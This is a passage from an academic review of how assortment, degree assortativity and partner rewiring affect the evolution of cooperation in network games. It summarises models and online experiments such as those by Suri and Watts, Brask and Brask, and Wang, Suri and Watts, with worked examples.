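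Family is only one source of assortment. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Hauert (2025), in *Positive and negative selective assortment*, trace the distinction between structural and selective assortment to Eshel and Cavalli-Sforza (1982). Assortment is structural when players live among their own kind, for instance because offspring settle nearby or people imitate those around them. It is selective when a player inspects several candidates and chooses one as a partner. The usual model of structural assortment assumes that a player meets its own type with a fixed probability $a$ and otherwise meets someone at random.

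Bergstrom's *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation* (2003) named the difference $P(C\mid C)-P(C\mid D)$ the "index of assortativity". Bergstrom calculated it for relatives who inherit strategies through genes or culture, and connected it to Hamilton's theory. When every player has one partner, the index equals a correlation coefficient that the geneticist Sewall Wright had introduced for mating. It also equals Newman's coefficient for two categories, so geneticists, economists and physicists arrived at the same measure separately.

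Under selective assortment, $a$ depends on the share $x$ of cooperators. In the model that Izquierdo and colleagues extend, a player samples several others and picks one with its own strategy if the sample contains any. With samples of two, $a=2x(1-x)$, which is 0.5 when half the population cooperates and 0.18 when a tenth does, because rare cooperators seldom find each other. At $b/c=3$, cooperators earn more only while $x$ is between 21% and 79%. Below 21% they die out, and above it they settle at 79%. Larger samples widen this range, but full cooperation is never stable in the prisoner's dilemma, because a lone defector among cooperators has only cooperators to choose from.

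Fletcher and Doebeli argue that the evolution of cooperation depends fundamentally on whether carriers of a cooperative trait receive more help than others do, whoever gives it, and not on relatedness. They imagine bacteria that can produce a shared enzyme through either of two independent genetic switches. Carriers of one switch could receive all their help from carriers of the other, so altruism would spread without any bacterium helping its own genotype. In their view, kin selection, group selection and reciprocity are partly different ways of accounting for the same process, and the main problem is to find what produces this assortment. For networks, that means finding which arrangements of links put cooperators next to cooperators and keep them there.

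### Whether unlike pairs can help

If assortment is negative, cooperators meet defectors more often than defectors do. Cooperators then earn less than defectors in the donation game, because $ab$ is negative and $c$ is positive. The threshold in the public goods game is also positive whenever $M$ is below $N$, so negative assortment cannot reach it.

Even an unstructured population has slight negative assortment, because players can't meet themselves. If all $n$ players meet one another, each cooperator has one fewer cooperator among its partners than each defector does, so $a=-1/(n-1)$. This is why selection can favour spite but never cooperation in the donation game on a fully connected network. Fletcher and Doebeli give an extreme case for public goods games, in which every group contains exactly one cooperator. Cooperators then never receive help and defectors always do, so defectors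 win however large $M$ is, even when a cooperator gets back more than it contributes.

Pairing cooperators with defectors can still raise the population's total earnings. Miller and Knowles (2016), in *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks*, place equal numbers of cooperators and defectors on a network where everyone has four neighbours, and have them play the weak prisoner's dilemma with $T=2$.

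| Each player's neighbours | Cooperator earns | Defector earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of each strategy | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| All of the other strategy | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| All of its own strategy | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Average earnings are highest in the layout where cooperators earn nothing and lowest in the only layout where they beat defectors. The gain from unlike pairs is specific to this game, where a cooperator and a defector together earn as much as two cooperators. In the donation game, a cooperator adds $b-c$ to the total whoever its partner is, so rearranging the players changes who gets the earnings but not the total.

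A task that needs only one contributor is a better case for pairing cooperators with defectors. Suppose both players receive $b$ if at least one of them contributes, and each contributor loses $c$. Two cooperators waste a contribution and two defectors get nothing, so for a fixed number of cooperators, the average payoff is highest when as many as possible are paired with defectors. With $b=3$, $c=1$ and 40% of players cooperating, the average payoff is 1.52 under random pairing and 2 when every cooperator is paired with a defector.

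The advantage disappears once players can switch strategy. A cooperator earns $b-c$ whomever it meets, and a defector earns $b(1-a)x$ on average. Whichever strategy earns more spreads until the two are equal, at

$$x=\frac{b-c}{b(1-a)},$$

or until everyone cooperates, if $a$ is at least $c/b$. Either way the average payoff is $b-c$.

| $a$, with $b=3$ and $c=1$ | Average payoff with 40% cooperating | Cooperators at equilibrium | Average payoff at equilibrium |
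|---|---|---|---|
| −2/3 | 2.00 | 40% | 2 |
| 0 | 1.52 | 67% | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1.28 | 100% | 2 |

Negative assortment therefore reduces the number of contributors without making anyone better off in the long run. When defectors find contributors easily, defection has an advantage, and more players defect until that advantage is gone.

Izquierdo and colleagues reach a similar result for selective assortment when players seek partners with the opposite strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, this preference makes no significant difference because defection wins anyway. In the snowdrift game, players who sample many candidates almost always end up in mixed pairs, where a cooperator earns $S$ and a defector earns $T$. Cooperators therefore gain only if $S$ is larger than $T$, and in most snowdrift games it is smaller. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 3, a cooperator facing a defector earns 1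 and the defector earns 4, and half the population cooperates under random matching. When players sample two candidates, cooperation falls to 14% if they seek their opposites and rises to 86% if they seek their own kind. Strong negative assortment can even create a stable state of near-total defection in some games where cooperation would otherwise always be the better choice.

### Assortativity among cooperators

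Strategy assortment and degree assortativity are easy to confuse, but they can have opposite signs on the same network. One example is the pair of ten-leaf stars joined at their hubs, with cooperators on one star and defectors on the other. Degree assortativity, $r$, is −0.91. Of the cooperators' 21 link ends, 20 lead to cooperators, compared with one of the defectors' 21, so $a=0.90$, close to its maximum of 1. Deleting the defectors to calculate cooperator-only assortativity leaves a single star, so $r_C=-1$, the lowest possible value.

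The claim that cooperation does better when cooperators are "assortative among themselves" is therefore ambiguous, since it could refer to $a$ or $r_C$. The theory behind the claim, from Hamilton to Fletcher and Doebeli, uses $a$. Miller and Knowles also use "assortativity" in this sense. Their layouts have no variation in degree, and they argue that the grouping of like strategies is the essential requirement for cooperation on networks, while unequal degrees only add to its rewards. Nath and colleagues measured $r_C$ and found no real correlation between it and cooperation.

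The second finding is not evidence against the first, because $r_C$ leaves out cooperators' links to defectors. Testing the older claim on Nath and colleagues' networks would require recording $a$ as cooperation rose or fell.

When players accumulate payoffs, however, $a$ alone doesn't settle who earns more. If cooperators have $k_C$ neighbours on average and defectors have $k_D$, cooperators accumulate more when

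$$k_C\,[\,b\,P(C\mid C)-c\,]>k_D\,b\,P(C\mid D).$$

Without assortment, cooperators can still earn more than defectors if they have many more neighbours. For example, when $b=3$, $c=1$ and half of all link ends belong to cooperators, cooperators earn more if they have over three times as many neighbours as defectors.

### Cooperators in well-connected positions

In *Evolution of cooperation in networks with well-connected cooperators*, Brask and Brask (2024) tested this kind of advantage by choosing where cooperators start. They used networks of 1,000 players with an average degree of 10. Half were scale-free, and half were random networks, in which most players have close to the average number of neighbours. They also made a strongly degree-assortative version of each type with Xulvi-Brunet and Sokolov's rewiring method, keeping all players connected.

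Brask and Brask started half the players as cooperators, choosing them at random, drawing them one by one with probability proportional to degree, or taking the 500 players with the most connections. Players accumulated payoffs from the weak prisoner's dilemma or the snowdrift game and copied each other by proportional imitation. Brask and Brask ran each setting 50 times for 10,000 rounds and used the last 100 rounds for their results.

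| Network | Game | Cooperators drawn by degree | Cooperators in the top 500 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-free | Both | Higher cooperation | Higher, by almost the same amount |
| Random | Both | Negligible effect | Negligible effect |
| Assortative scale-free | Prisoner's dilemma | Higher | Higher still |
| Assortative scale-free | Snowdrift | Very little effect | Very little effect |
| Assortative random | Prisoner's dilemma | No effect | Much higher at every $T$ above 1 |
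| Assortative random | Snowdrift | No effect | Higher when cooperating is costly |

The effects are relative to random placement of cooperators. When cooperators were not placed in favourable positions, degree-assortative networks had less cooperation than ordinary ones, as Rong, Li and Wang had found.

On the ordinary networks, links don't depend on strategy, so $a$ starts near 0 wherever the cooperators are placed, and their only advantage is degree. From the usual degree distributions, nodes in the best-connected half of a scale-free network of this kind have about 14.5 neighbours each and the rest about 5.5, compared with about 12.5 and 7.5 on the random network. The ratio is 2.6 on the scale-free network, which is more than any temptation up to 2, but only 1.7 on the random network. This fits Brask and Brask's explanation that the extra links are worth too little on random networks to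 change the outcome. The account is incomplete, because it predicts some early advantage on random networks at low temptations, where they found no lasting effect.

Placing cooperators by degree on a degree-assortative network also creates assortment by strategy, although neither degree mixing nor placement produces much of it alone. If every link joined players of equal degree, making the top half by degree cooperators would put $a$ close to 1 at the start. Choosing cooperators with probability proportional to degree would give an $a$ of only about 0.2 on the scale-free network and 0.04 on the random one, where degrees vary too little to separate the strategies. The results follow the same order as these rough figures, since this looser placement helped on the assortative scale-free networks and did nothing on the assortative random ones.

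Brask and Brask trace the gain to the few links that connect clusters of players with similar degree. Suppose that $T=2$, and that each cooperator in one cluster has 12 neighbours and each defector in the next has eight. A cooperator with 11 cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour in the other cluster earns 11. That defector earns 2, so it can't convert the cooperator. A defector would need at least six cooperating neighbours to earn more than 11, and few players have that many links to another cluster.

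A defector inside the cooperating cluster, with 12 cooperating neighbours, earns 24 while each neighbour earns 11. A neighbour who picks it for comparison therefore copies it with probability 13/24, or 0.54. About one neighbour converts every two rounds, and the converts then exploit the remaining cooperators. Brask and Brask call such defectors Trojan horses. Drawing cooperators by degree leaves some defectors in every cluster, which is why it failed on the assortative random networks where perfect placement succeeded.

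In the runs with perfect placement, the average degree of defectors rose in sudden steps separated by long pauses, as defection spread through one cluster and then stalled at the bridge to the next. Degree assortativity slowed the spread of defection in these runs but didn't reverse it. Average cooperation stayed above about 20% at every temptation value in the prisoner's dilemma, higher than on the assortative scale-free networks. But a run that ends during a pause may not have reached its final state, so some of the surviving cooperation might disappear in longer simulations.

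Brask and Brask warn that experiments with people usually involve few groups, so if the more cooperative participants end up in good positions by chance, the result could look like an effect of the network.

### When experimenters decide who meets whom

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, recruited participants through an online labour market and placed them on networks of 24. Every player had five neighbours, so the networks did not differ in degree mixing. They ranged from four separate groups of six, where all of a player's neighbours were neighbours of each other, to a random network where almost none were. In each of ten rounds, players decided how many of ten points to contribute to a public good they shared with their neighbours.

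Suri and Watts found no significant difference in contributions between the networks in any round (the smallest p-value was 0.17), although one might expect tightly knit groups to reinforce cooperation if people cooperate when others do. They ran only three to eight games per network among human players, so they could have missed small differences. But the contribution curves had similar shapes, and much of the gap between them was present in the first round, before the network could have had an effect. Suri and Watts argue that starting differences also explain why Cassar had earlier reported significantly different levels of cooperation on three networks.

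To find out why, they replaced four players with programs that either always contributed everything or always contributed nothing, and placed them so that nearly every participant had exactly one as a neighbour. Programs that contributed everything raised the other players' contributions and programs that contributed nothing lowered them, so people did respond to their neighbours. The response was about as strong on the random network as in the closed groups. Closed triangles made neighbours' contributions more alike around both kinds of program, so strategy assortment can rise with no gain in cooperation.

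Suri and Watts ran 20 more games with the four generous programs placed in two adjacent pairs. Participants next to two programs contributed more than those next to none, but less than those next to one, apparently because so much generosity tempted them to take advantage. Participants two links away from a program contributed slightly less than people in the same positions had in games without programs, so cooperation did not spread past direct neighbours.

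The result bears only indirectly on the simulations, because the participants saw their neighbours' contributions and their own earnings but not their neighbours' earnings. They could imitate generous neighbours but had no direct way to imitate successful ones. They also couldn't drop a partner, unlike participants in a later experiment by Wang, Suri and Watts.

In *Assortment, but not knowledge of assortment, affects cooperation and individual success*, Junikka, Molleman and colleagues (2017) imposed assortment directly. Their 240 participants played in sessions of 16. For ten rounds, groups of four changed at random, and each player divided 20 points between a private account and a common pot, which was doubled and shared equally among the group. The researchers then ranked the players by their average contribution and formed fixed groups for another 15 rounds. In some sessions the four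 highest contributors made up one group, the next four another, and so on, while in others the groups were random. The researchers told some of the sorted players how the groups were formed and where they ranked.

With four players and a doubled pot, the public goods condition gives a threshold of $a=1/3$. A player loses half a point for each point it contributes, so its partners' average contribution must be at least a third of a point higher to make up for it. Assortment in the sorted groups was well above this threshold. In the first round after uninformed sorting, the four tiers contributed 15.6, 15.6, 13.3 and 9.8 on average. A member of the top group would earn 35.6 and a member of the bottom group 29.8. If one player from each tier had formed a group with the same contributions, the highest contributor would have earned 31.5 and the lowest 37.3. Average earnings are the same in both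 cases, but the ranking reverses.

Over the 15 rounds, each extra point of average contribution in the first stage was associated with 1.88 more points of earnings per round in sorted groups whose members weren't told they were among like-minded players, and 1.78 more in sorted groups whose members were told. In random groups, it was associated with only 0.19 more points, which was not statistically different from zero. Sorting did not change the average contribution across all players, but it widened the differences between them. The most cooperative players contributed somewhat more than their counterparts in random groups, and the least cooperative contributed less. Telling people that they were among like-minded players had no effect, even in the first round after they learned it.

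The experiment is strong evidence that assortment makes cooperation profitable, because the researchers imposed the assortment themselves. Whether cooperation would then spread depends on whom people compare themselves with. Participants saw only their own group's earnings, and the lowest contributor in any group earns the most, however the group was formed. Contributions fell over time in every tier, including the top one. In Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues' simulations, cooperation likewise never took hold when players ignored what a partner earned in other groups.

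### Sorting by traits and temperaments

Real people rarely see each other's strategies and often choose company by other traits. *Evolution of cooperation in multiplex interaction networks* (Chen, Chen and Fu, 2026) models players with two visible traits. They play one game with those who share the first trait and another with those who share the second, and their payoffs add up. Anyone can learn from anyone else, so only the games depend on homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people. Players copy trait and strategy together unless one of them mutates, so a trait unrelated to cooperation can come to predict it.

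Under weak selection, Chen and colleagues find a separate condition for each game. In the donation game it is

$$\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma+1}\,b>c,$$

where $\sigma$ depends on the number of variants of the trait and on the mutation rates. The fraction plays the role of $a$. For 50 players, with strategies mutating 4% of the time and traits 2%, it is 0.11 when the trait has three variants and 0.22 when the number of variants is unlimited. The benefit must therefore be 9.4 times the cost in the first case and 4.6 times in the second. More variants divide the population more finely, so that players who share one are likelier to have a recent common ancestor.

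An intermediate mutation rate for the trait also favors cooperation. With three variants, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is about 59 if the trait mutates 0.2% of the time, because nearly everyone then has the same variant. It falls to 7 at 10% and rises to about 14 at 40%, when a shared trait is weak evidence of a shared strategy. Under stronger selection, the effects of the two games can no longer be treated separately. In simulations at intermediate selection strengths, adding a second, identical prisoner's dilemma lowered cooperation, as did pairing the prisoner's dilemma with a snowdrift game. Chen and colleagues leave open what happens when people seek out partners who differ from them.

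In *Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026), players choose their best response to their neighbours instead of copying successful players. They care about their own payoffs, to varying degrees about their neighbours' payoffs, and about agreeing with friends and disagreeing with enemies. As a result, some always cooperate, some always defect, conformists do what most of their neighbours do, and rebels do the opposite.

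Cao and colleagues applied the model to friendship and enmity data from 13 schools, using students' reported prosociality to set how much each student cares about others. In the three school networks that contained both conformists and rebels, the cooperation rate was close to the combined share of conformists and steady cooperators, and their simplified equations matched the simulations to within a few percentage points.

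They also asked when everyone except the steady defectors would keep cooperating. Conformists should have more links to steady cooperators than to steady defectors, and rebels the reverse. The requirement is severe for rebels because, if everyone else cooperates, a rebel keeps cooperating only if most of its neighbours are steady defectors. Links between cooperating rebels and steady defectors lower $a$ but sustain cooperation, which they cannot do among players who copy whoever earns more. The school data describe real friendships, but the cooperation rates come from the model, and nobody has yet observed whether students with more enemies than friends behave like the model's rebels.

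## Networks that the players rewire

In the experiments and models described so far, players mostly keep the neighbours they are given. Outside the laboratory, someone who has been cheated can stop dealing with the cheat. When players can drop links and form new ones, strategy assortment $a$ and degree assortativity $r$ both change during the game, so a high or low $r$ at the end may be a result of cooperation rather than its cause.

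### What dropping defectors does to both measures

Eight players sit on a ring in the order C C D D C C D D. Each has one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, so $a$ is 0, and $r$ is undefined because all degrees are equal. In the weak prisoner's dilemma at $T=1.5$, each cooperator earns 1 and each defector earns 1.5.

Now player 2, a cooperator, drops its defecting neighbour and links to player 5, another cooperator. Player 1 then drops its defecting neighbour and also links to player 5. Finally, the cooperators cut their last two links to defectors and add the two links still missing among themselves. Nobody changes strategy.

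| Stage | $a$ | $r$ | Average cooperator earns | Average defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1.5 |
| One link moved | 0.24 | −0.07 | 1.5 | 1.13 |
| Two links moved | 0.47 | −0.14 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Cooperators fully linked to each other | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Strategy assortment rises at every step, and the cooperators overtake the defectors after one move. Degree assortativity $r$ first falls, because the moved links go to player 5, who becomes a small hub among players with one or two links. It then jumps to its maximum of 1 when the links are spread evenly, because every cooperator then has three neighbours, every defector has one, and the two groups have separated. The sign of $r$ therefore depends on how the new links are shared among the cooperators.

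Defectors also prefer cooperating partners, and their rewiring works against assortment. If player 4, a defector, had moved first and replaced its link to the defector beside it with a link to player 2, $a$ would have fallen from 0 to −0.27.

Fu, Chen and colleagues, in *Promotion of cooperation induced by the interplay between structure and game dynamics*, simulated this process starting with 10,000 players, half of them cooperators, who had eight neighbours each. Players played six rounds of the weak prisoner's dilemma at $T=1.2$, accumulating payoffs and copying by the Fermi rule after each round. Then 100 randomly chosen players each dropped the neighbour who had defected most often and linked to one of that neighbour's other neighbours. A player with only one link could not lose it. Players thus had 60,000 chances to copy for every 100 to rewire.

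Cooperation fell at first and then rose to 100%. Links between cooperators multiplied and links between defectors became rare. Fu and colleagues give $r$ as 0 at the start, though it is strictly undefined there, and it became negative as the game went on because of the rewiring rule. A player with many links is a neighbour of many others, so anyone who picks a neighbour's neighbour at random is likely to pick that player. Well-connected players therefore gain still more links, as player 5 did, and the final network had a few very large hubs.

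Rewiring had to keep pace with copying for cooperators to take over. In populations of 1,000, enough players had to rewire after each set of rounds, and the number needed rose with the temptation to defect, the average degree and the strength of selection. With 200 players rewiring each time, cooperators died out if the population played too many rounds between rewirings.

The network in the large run had no degree correlation at the start and became disassortative while players were abandoning defectors. Finding full cooperation on a disassortative network at the end therefore does not by itself show that either produced the other. By then $a$ was undefined, because no defectors were left to compare with the cooperators. The hubs may well have helped cooperation once they had formed, as they do on fixed networks. Measuring that effect would require freezing the final network, assigning strategies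 at random again and comparing the outcome with that on a neutral network with the same degrees.

Imposing the assortment is another way to separate cause from effect. In *Assortative attachment promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma game*, Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues (2013) gave each player a probability of cooperating between 0 and 1 and allowed links only between players with similar probabilities. Cooperation became more robust. Because the linking rule was imposed, this is better evidence of causation than a correlation, but the players were matched by behaviour, so the result does not show the effect of $r$.

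### Mild dilemmas, harsh dilemmas and the sign of r

The direction in which $r$ moves also depends on the game. Tanimoto (2009), in *Promotion of cooperation through co-evolution of networks and strategy*, let players update links and strategies together in every time step. The model removes a link to the most disadvantageous neighbour and replaces it in one of three ways:

- with a link to a random player
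- with a link to a player chosen with probability proportional to degree, so that one with 20 links is ten times likelier to gain a link than one with two
- with a link to a random neighbour of a remaining neighbour.

Cooperation could overcome the prisoner's dilemma in this model, and several cooperators became hubs in a network with unequal degrees and a positive $r$. Rewiring was counterproductive in two other games, Leader and Hero, in which a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators. With $T=1.8$ and $S=1.4$, a cooperator and a defector earn a total of 3.2, while two cooperators earn 2. Players do best by taking turns in these games, and rewiring hinders this by building groups of steady cooperators.

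*The effect of assortative mixing on emerging cooperation* (2009) and Tanimoto's longer study of 2010 then varied the strength of the dilemma. When it was weak, the network became assortative and the players reached cooperation easily. When it was strong, the degrees became very unequal and $r$ turned negative. Tanimoto writes that solving the stronger dilemma requires a negative $r$.

A calculation suggests why harsh games should produce large hubs. Let $T=1+g$ and $S=-g$, with 0 for mutual defection, so that a larger $g$ makes the dilemma harsher. Suppose players accumulate payoffs, and a cooperator with $k$ neighbours, half of them cooperators, faces a defector who exploits two cooperators. The cooperator earns $k(1-g)/2$ and the defector earns $2(1+g)$, so the cooperator is ahead when

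$$k>\frac{4(1+g)}{1-g}.$$

The cooperator needs five neighbours at $g=0.1$ and 37 at $g=0.8$. If players have four links on average, many can have five, but very few can have 37, and those few must link mostly to players with hardly any other links. That makes $r$ negative almost automatically. In the earlier example with six hubs and 60 leaves, $r$ was −0.15 even when every hub was linked to every other. The negative $r$ in harsh dilemmas could therefore be a side effect of hub size, and the simulations do not show that cooperation needs the disassortative links themselves. The evidence that disassortative mixing helps under strong temptation is more direct on fixed networks, where degrees stay the same.

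Tanimoto's 2013 model produced an assortative network in a different way, by mixing learners, who copy their neighbours, with teachers, who pass on their own strategy. The population cooperated more than learners alone did on a fixed scale-free network, and its degrees roughly followed a scale-free pattern. Tanimoto suggests that this may explain why assortative networks are adaptive in human society. However, the extra cooperation cannot be attributed to positive $r$, because the fixed network had neither teachers nor rewiring.

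In *Evolutionary games and the emergence of complex networks*, players changed their neighbourhoods to raise their own payoffs, and the process could settle in a state where no player would gain by changing strategy or links. This network too was assortative in some regimes, about as strongly as real coauthorship networks. Together with the negative $r$ that Fu and colleagues found in a mild dilemma, this shows that the sign of $r$ can depend on the rule for choosing a new partner as well as on the strength of the dilemma.

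When players in a public goods game change both their links and their strategies, the network becomes assortative, but cooperation improves only slightly. Changing partners discourages cooperation in this game, although it promotes cooperation in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. One possible reason is that cooperators with more neighbours must contribute more. If every player hosts a group and cooperators contribute 1 to each group they belong to, each new neighbour adds another contribution. The new neighbour also enlarges the cooperator's own group, so the cooperator gets back a smaller share of what it contributes there.

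Moreira, Pacheco and Santos consider cooperators who contribute the same total however many games they join. They let both strategies and links change, and conclude that the inequality of degrees that emerges is crucial for cooperation to appear and remain stable. The contrast matches the results on fixed scale-free networks, where cooperation survived at a much lower $M$ with a cost per player than with a cost per game.

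However, rewiring can support cooperation even without hubs that earn high total payoffs. *Evolution of cooperation is a robust outcome in the prisoner's dilemma* (2010) used averaged payoffs, which remove a hub's main advantage. Mutual cooperation gave each player 0.5, and a cooperator lost 0.5 to a defector who gained 1. This is a donation game with $b/c=2$, in which cooperators need $a$ above 1/2 to earn more per game than defectors. Cooperation still emerged, except under one copying rule that also works against cooperators on fixed networks. If hubs have no payoff advantage, rewiring must help mainly by changing whom cooperators meet.

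### Links that respond at once

Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026), in *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, take rewiring to its limit by letting links adjust instantly to behaviour. Each player has a level of cooperation $x$ between 0 and 1, which is its probability of cooperating. The link between players $i$ and $j$ has strength

$$a_{ij}=\frac{x_i+x_j}{2},$$

so two full cooperators have a link of strength 1, a cooperator and a defector have one of strength 1/2, and two defectors have none. Players accumulate payoffs from the donation game, weighted by the strength of their links. Each then moves its level towards those of its neighbours, faster towards neighbours who earn more. The "mean-field" in the title refers to the mathematics, which follows the distribution of levels in a very large population instead of tracking individuals.

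With these link strengths, a player's payoff is proportional to $(b-c)\,m\,x-c\,x^2$, apart from a term that is the same for everyone, where $m$ is the average level in the population. The first part is the gain from attracting stronger links and the second is the rising cost of using them. Of two players at levels $x$ and $y$, the more cooperative one earns more when

$$(b-c)\,m>c\,(x+y).$$

When the population has nearly agreed on one level, $x$ and $y$ are both close to $m$, and the condition becomes $b>3c$. On a complete network, where all links have equal strength, all players receive the same benefit, so the less cooperative of any two players earns more, whatever $b$ is.

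Russell and colleagues compared the two networks in simulations that started with levels spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network with responsive links never ended with less cooperation than the other. The difference was negligible when $b$ was well below $3c$. Above $3c$ it was large, and larger still when payoffs influenced copying more strongly.

They also analysed a population that begins with only full cooperators and full defectors. If $b>3c$ and the share of cooperators lies strictly between $c/(b-c)$ and $1-c/(b-c)$, the final level of cooperation approaches 100% as selection gets stronger. At $b=5c$, this range runs from a quarter to three quarters. Even when payoffs have no influence, the final level is higher than on the complete network, because defectors have links only to cooperators and so move towards cooperation faster than cooperators move away from it. With half the players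 cooperating at the start, it is $\sqrt{0.5\times1.5/2}=0.61$ rather than 0.5.

That last point makes the label "assortative" misleading if it refers to $a$. Suppose half the population cooperates fully and the rest defects. Weighted by strength, two thirds of a cooperator's links lead to cooperators. All of a defector's links do, because defectors have no links to each other. This gives $a=2/3-1=-1/3$, and $r$, calculated from the same weights, is also −1/3. Cooperators are therefore less likely than defectors to meet a cooperator, but they can still earn more because they have three times as much total link strength. They do so when $3(2b/3-c)>b$, which is again $b>3c$.

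Without random variation, all players end at the same level of cooperation, within the population's initial range. Noise lets players try levels outside that range. In a simulation of 11 players with $b=4c$, small random changes moved the population towards cooperation on the responsive network and towards defection on the complete one. The proof that a stable long-run distribution exists applies only when the noise variance is above 4 per unit of time, whereas one of the main simulations used 0.01, so the evidence for stable cooperation at low noise is numerical.

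### People who choose their partners

The models assume that players leave defectors. Wang, Suri and Watts (2012), in *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, tested whether people do. They recruited 108 participants through an online labour market for 94 games, each with 24 players and 12 rounds. In 82 of the games, a cooperator gained 4 points from another cooperator and lost 1 to a defector, while a defector gained 7 from a cooperator and 1 from another defector. Players made one choice per round that applied to all their partners, and they could see every player's choices from up to five previous rounds.

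All players began with five partners, either in four closed groups of six or on a random network. Depending on the condition, they could make up to one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth round. Each change either cut a link, which needed no consent, or proposed one, which the other player had to accept. A rejected proposal still counted as a change, so players had a reason to propose links they expected others to accept. In a control condition, the links stayed fixed.

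When players could change partners at least every third round, cooperation stayed between 80% and 100% for most of the game, while it declined on fixed networks. Cooperation rose significantly with three changes per player in the whole game, but not with one. Each further increase in the rate of change raised cooperation by less. Wang and colleagues found no sign of the threshold that some theories predict, below which changing partners would make no difference. In the final rounds, cooperation collapsed to the same low level as on fixed networks.

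Cooperation was already higher in the first round, before anyone had changed a link, so assortment can't explain that part of the effect. Players probably cooperated because they expected to need partners or to lose them.

Wang and colleagues measured assortment by classifying links as joining two cooperators, two defectors, or one of each. They compared each type's share with the share expected if the players were shuffled among the positions. Links between cooperators were more common than expected, mixed links were less common, and links between defectors were about as common as expected.

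The last result implies that cooperators also had more partners. Suppose 18 of the 24 players cooperate. Shuffling gives about 55% of links between cooperators, 39% mixed and 5% between defectors. If the observed shares are 65%, 29% and 5%, cooperators make up 75% of the players but hold 80% of link ends, so on average they have a third more partners than defectors. In this example $a$ is only 0.09, so much of the pattern comes from cooperators having more partners.

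Cooperators seldom punished defectors by leaving them. Only 10% of changes to links were cuts, and cooperators accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors. The assortment arose mostly because cooperators avoided forming links with defectors, and because defectors proposed links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators. Cooperators were reluctant to cut links because leaving a defector saved them 1 point per round, while a new link to a cooperator brought 4. Defectors profited from every link, including those to each other.

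Players therefore kept adding links. When they could make three or five changes per round, nearly everyone was linked to everyone else by the fourth round. On a complete network of 24 players, $a$ is −1/23 regardless of who cooperates, so the network no longer protected cooperators. Players could no longer add links by then, so cutting one would not have used up a chance to add another. They still responded to a few defectors by defecting themselves instead of cutting links, and cooperation unravelled.

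In the other 12 games, Wang and colleagues changed the payoffs so that a cooperator lost 5 points instead of 1 against a defector, and two defectors each lost 1 point instead of gaining 1. This made leaving a defector worth more than finding a new cooperator.

| | Original payoffs | Changed payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator gains from a new link to a cooperator | 4 | 4 |
| Cooperator saves by leaving a defector | 1 | 5 |
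| Two linked defectors earn, each | 1 | −1 |
| Share of changes that were cuts | 10% | 22% |

Cooperation rose further and lasted longer. In seven of the nine games with rewiring, cooperation was above 90% in nine of the 12 rounds. Letting players change all 23 possible links per round worked no better than letting them change five. The improvement was not guaranteed, because harsher losses could have made people more cautious and less willing to cooperate.

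Measured assortment in these games was close to zero in the early rounds, when nearly everyone cooperated, and rose sharply near the end, when defection spread and cooperators tried to separate themselves. A round-by-round correlation would therefore link assortment with less cooperation. But the experimenters assigned the opportunity to change partners rather than assortment itself, and the experiment shows that this opportunity raised cooperation.

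Earlier experiments had found smaller effects of partner choice. In *Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation*, participants played a separate repeated game with each partner and could break links after each interaction. They mostly broke links to defectors, which produced clusters mostly of cooperators, and they cooperated more than participants on fixed networks. Wang and colleagues attribute their larger effects to letting players choose whom to approach and refuse proposals, whereas players in the earlier designs could change only randomly selected links.

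### What players need to know, and whether they need to leave

Melamed, Harrell and Simpson (2018), in *Cooperation, clustering, and assortative mixing in dynamic networks*, separated the chance to change partners from information about reputations. Their experiments had 2,675 participants. According to Northwestern University, 1,979 of them played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in 16 conditions. The networks started either clustered or random and were either fixed or changeable, and the players had different amounts of information about others' past behaviour.

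Initial clustering predicted cooperation on fixed networks but not on networks that players could rewire, where they could build their own clusters. Reputations influenced which partners players chose, but the level of cooperation depended only on whether players could change their links.

Cuesta, Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2018), in *Reputation is required for cooperation to emerge in dynamic networks*, objected that participants always knew their current partners' last actions when deciding which link to cut. Without that information, they argue, cooperation would have declined, as it did in an earlier experiment. The disagreement is partly about what counts as reputation. The experiment they criticise shows that people don't need to know how strangers have behaved, but Cuesta and colleagues are right that it doesn't show people can do without information about their own partners. Players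 in the simulations also need to know which neighbours have defected before they can drop them.

Melamed, Harrell and Simpson also found that when participants could choose separately for each partner, cooperation was as high on fixed networks as on changeable ones, which challenges the importance of rewiring. A player who must make one choice for all partners can't stop helping a defector without also stopping help to cooperators. In a donation game with $b=3$ and $c=1$, a player with three cooperating partners and one defecting partner earns 5 by cooperating with all four, and 6 by withholding help only from the defector. Separate choices thus let players direct cooperation towards cooperators without changing any links.

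*Co-evolution of behaviour and social network structure promotes human cooperation* doesn't fit easily with this. People in that experiment also played separately with each partner, yet being able to break links still raised cooperation. The two experiments differ in design, so choosing separately for each partner may replace rewiring only under some conditions.

The University of South Carolina's *The Social Structural Foundations of Reputation, Cooperation and Prosocial Behavior* (2019), the final report of the project behind the 2018 experiment, describes two further studies. In one, players could break some of their links but not others. The breakable links raised cooperation in the unbreakable ones as well. In the other, participants could choose partners by group identity, by reputation for cooperation, or by both. Sorting by identity promoted cooperation beyond the effects of reputation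 and of changing links, and it also increased clustering. Simulations based on the participants' behaviour modelled how such choices lead to segregation.

### Measuring assortment against chance

Tsvetkova, Wagner and Mao (2018), in *The emergence of inequality in social groups*, reanalysed 33 experiments from 18 published studies, including those of Suri and Watts and of Wang, Suri and Watts. Their main subject was unequal earnings, but for some of the experiments they also measured assortment, by calculating the correlation between the average cooperation of linked players over the whole game, using the links in the final network. This extends $a$ to players who cooperate some of the time.

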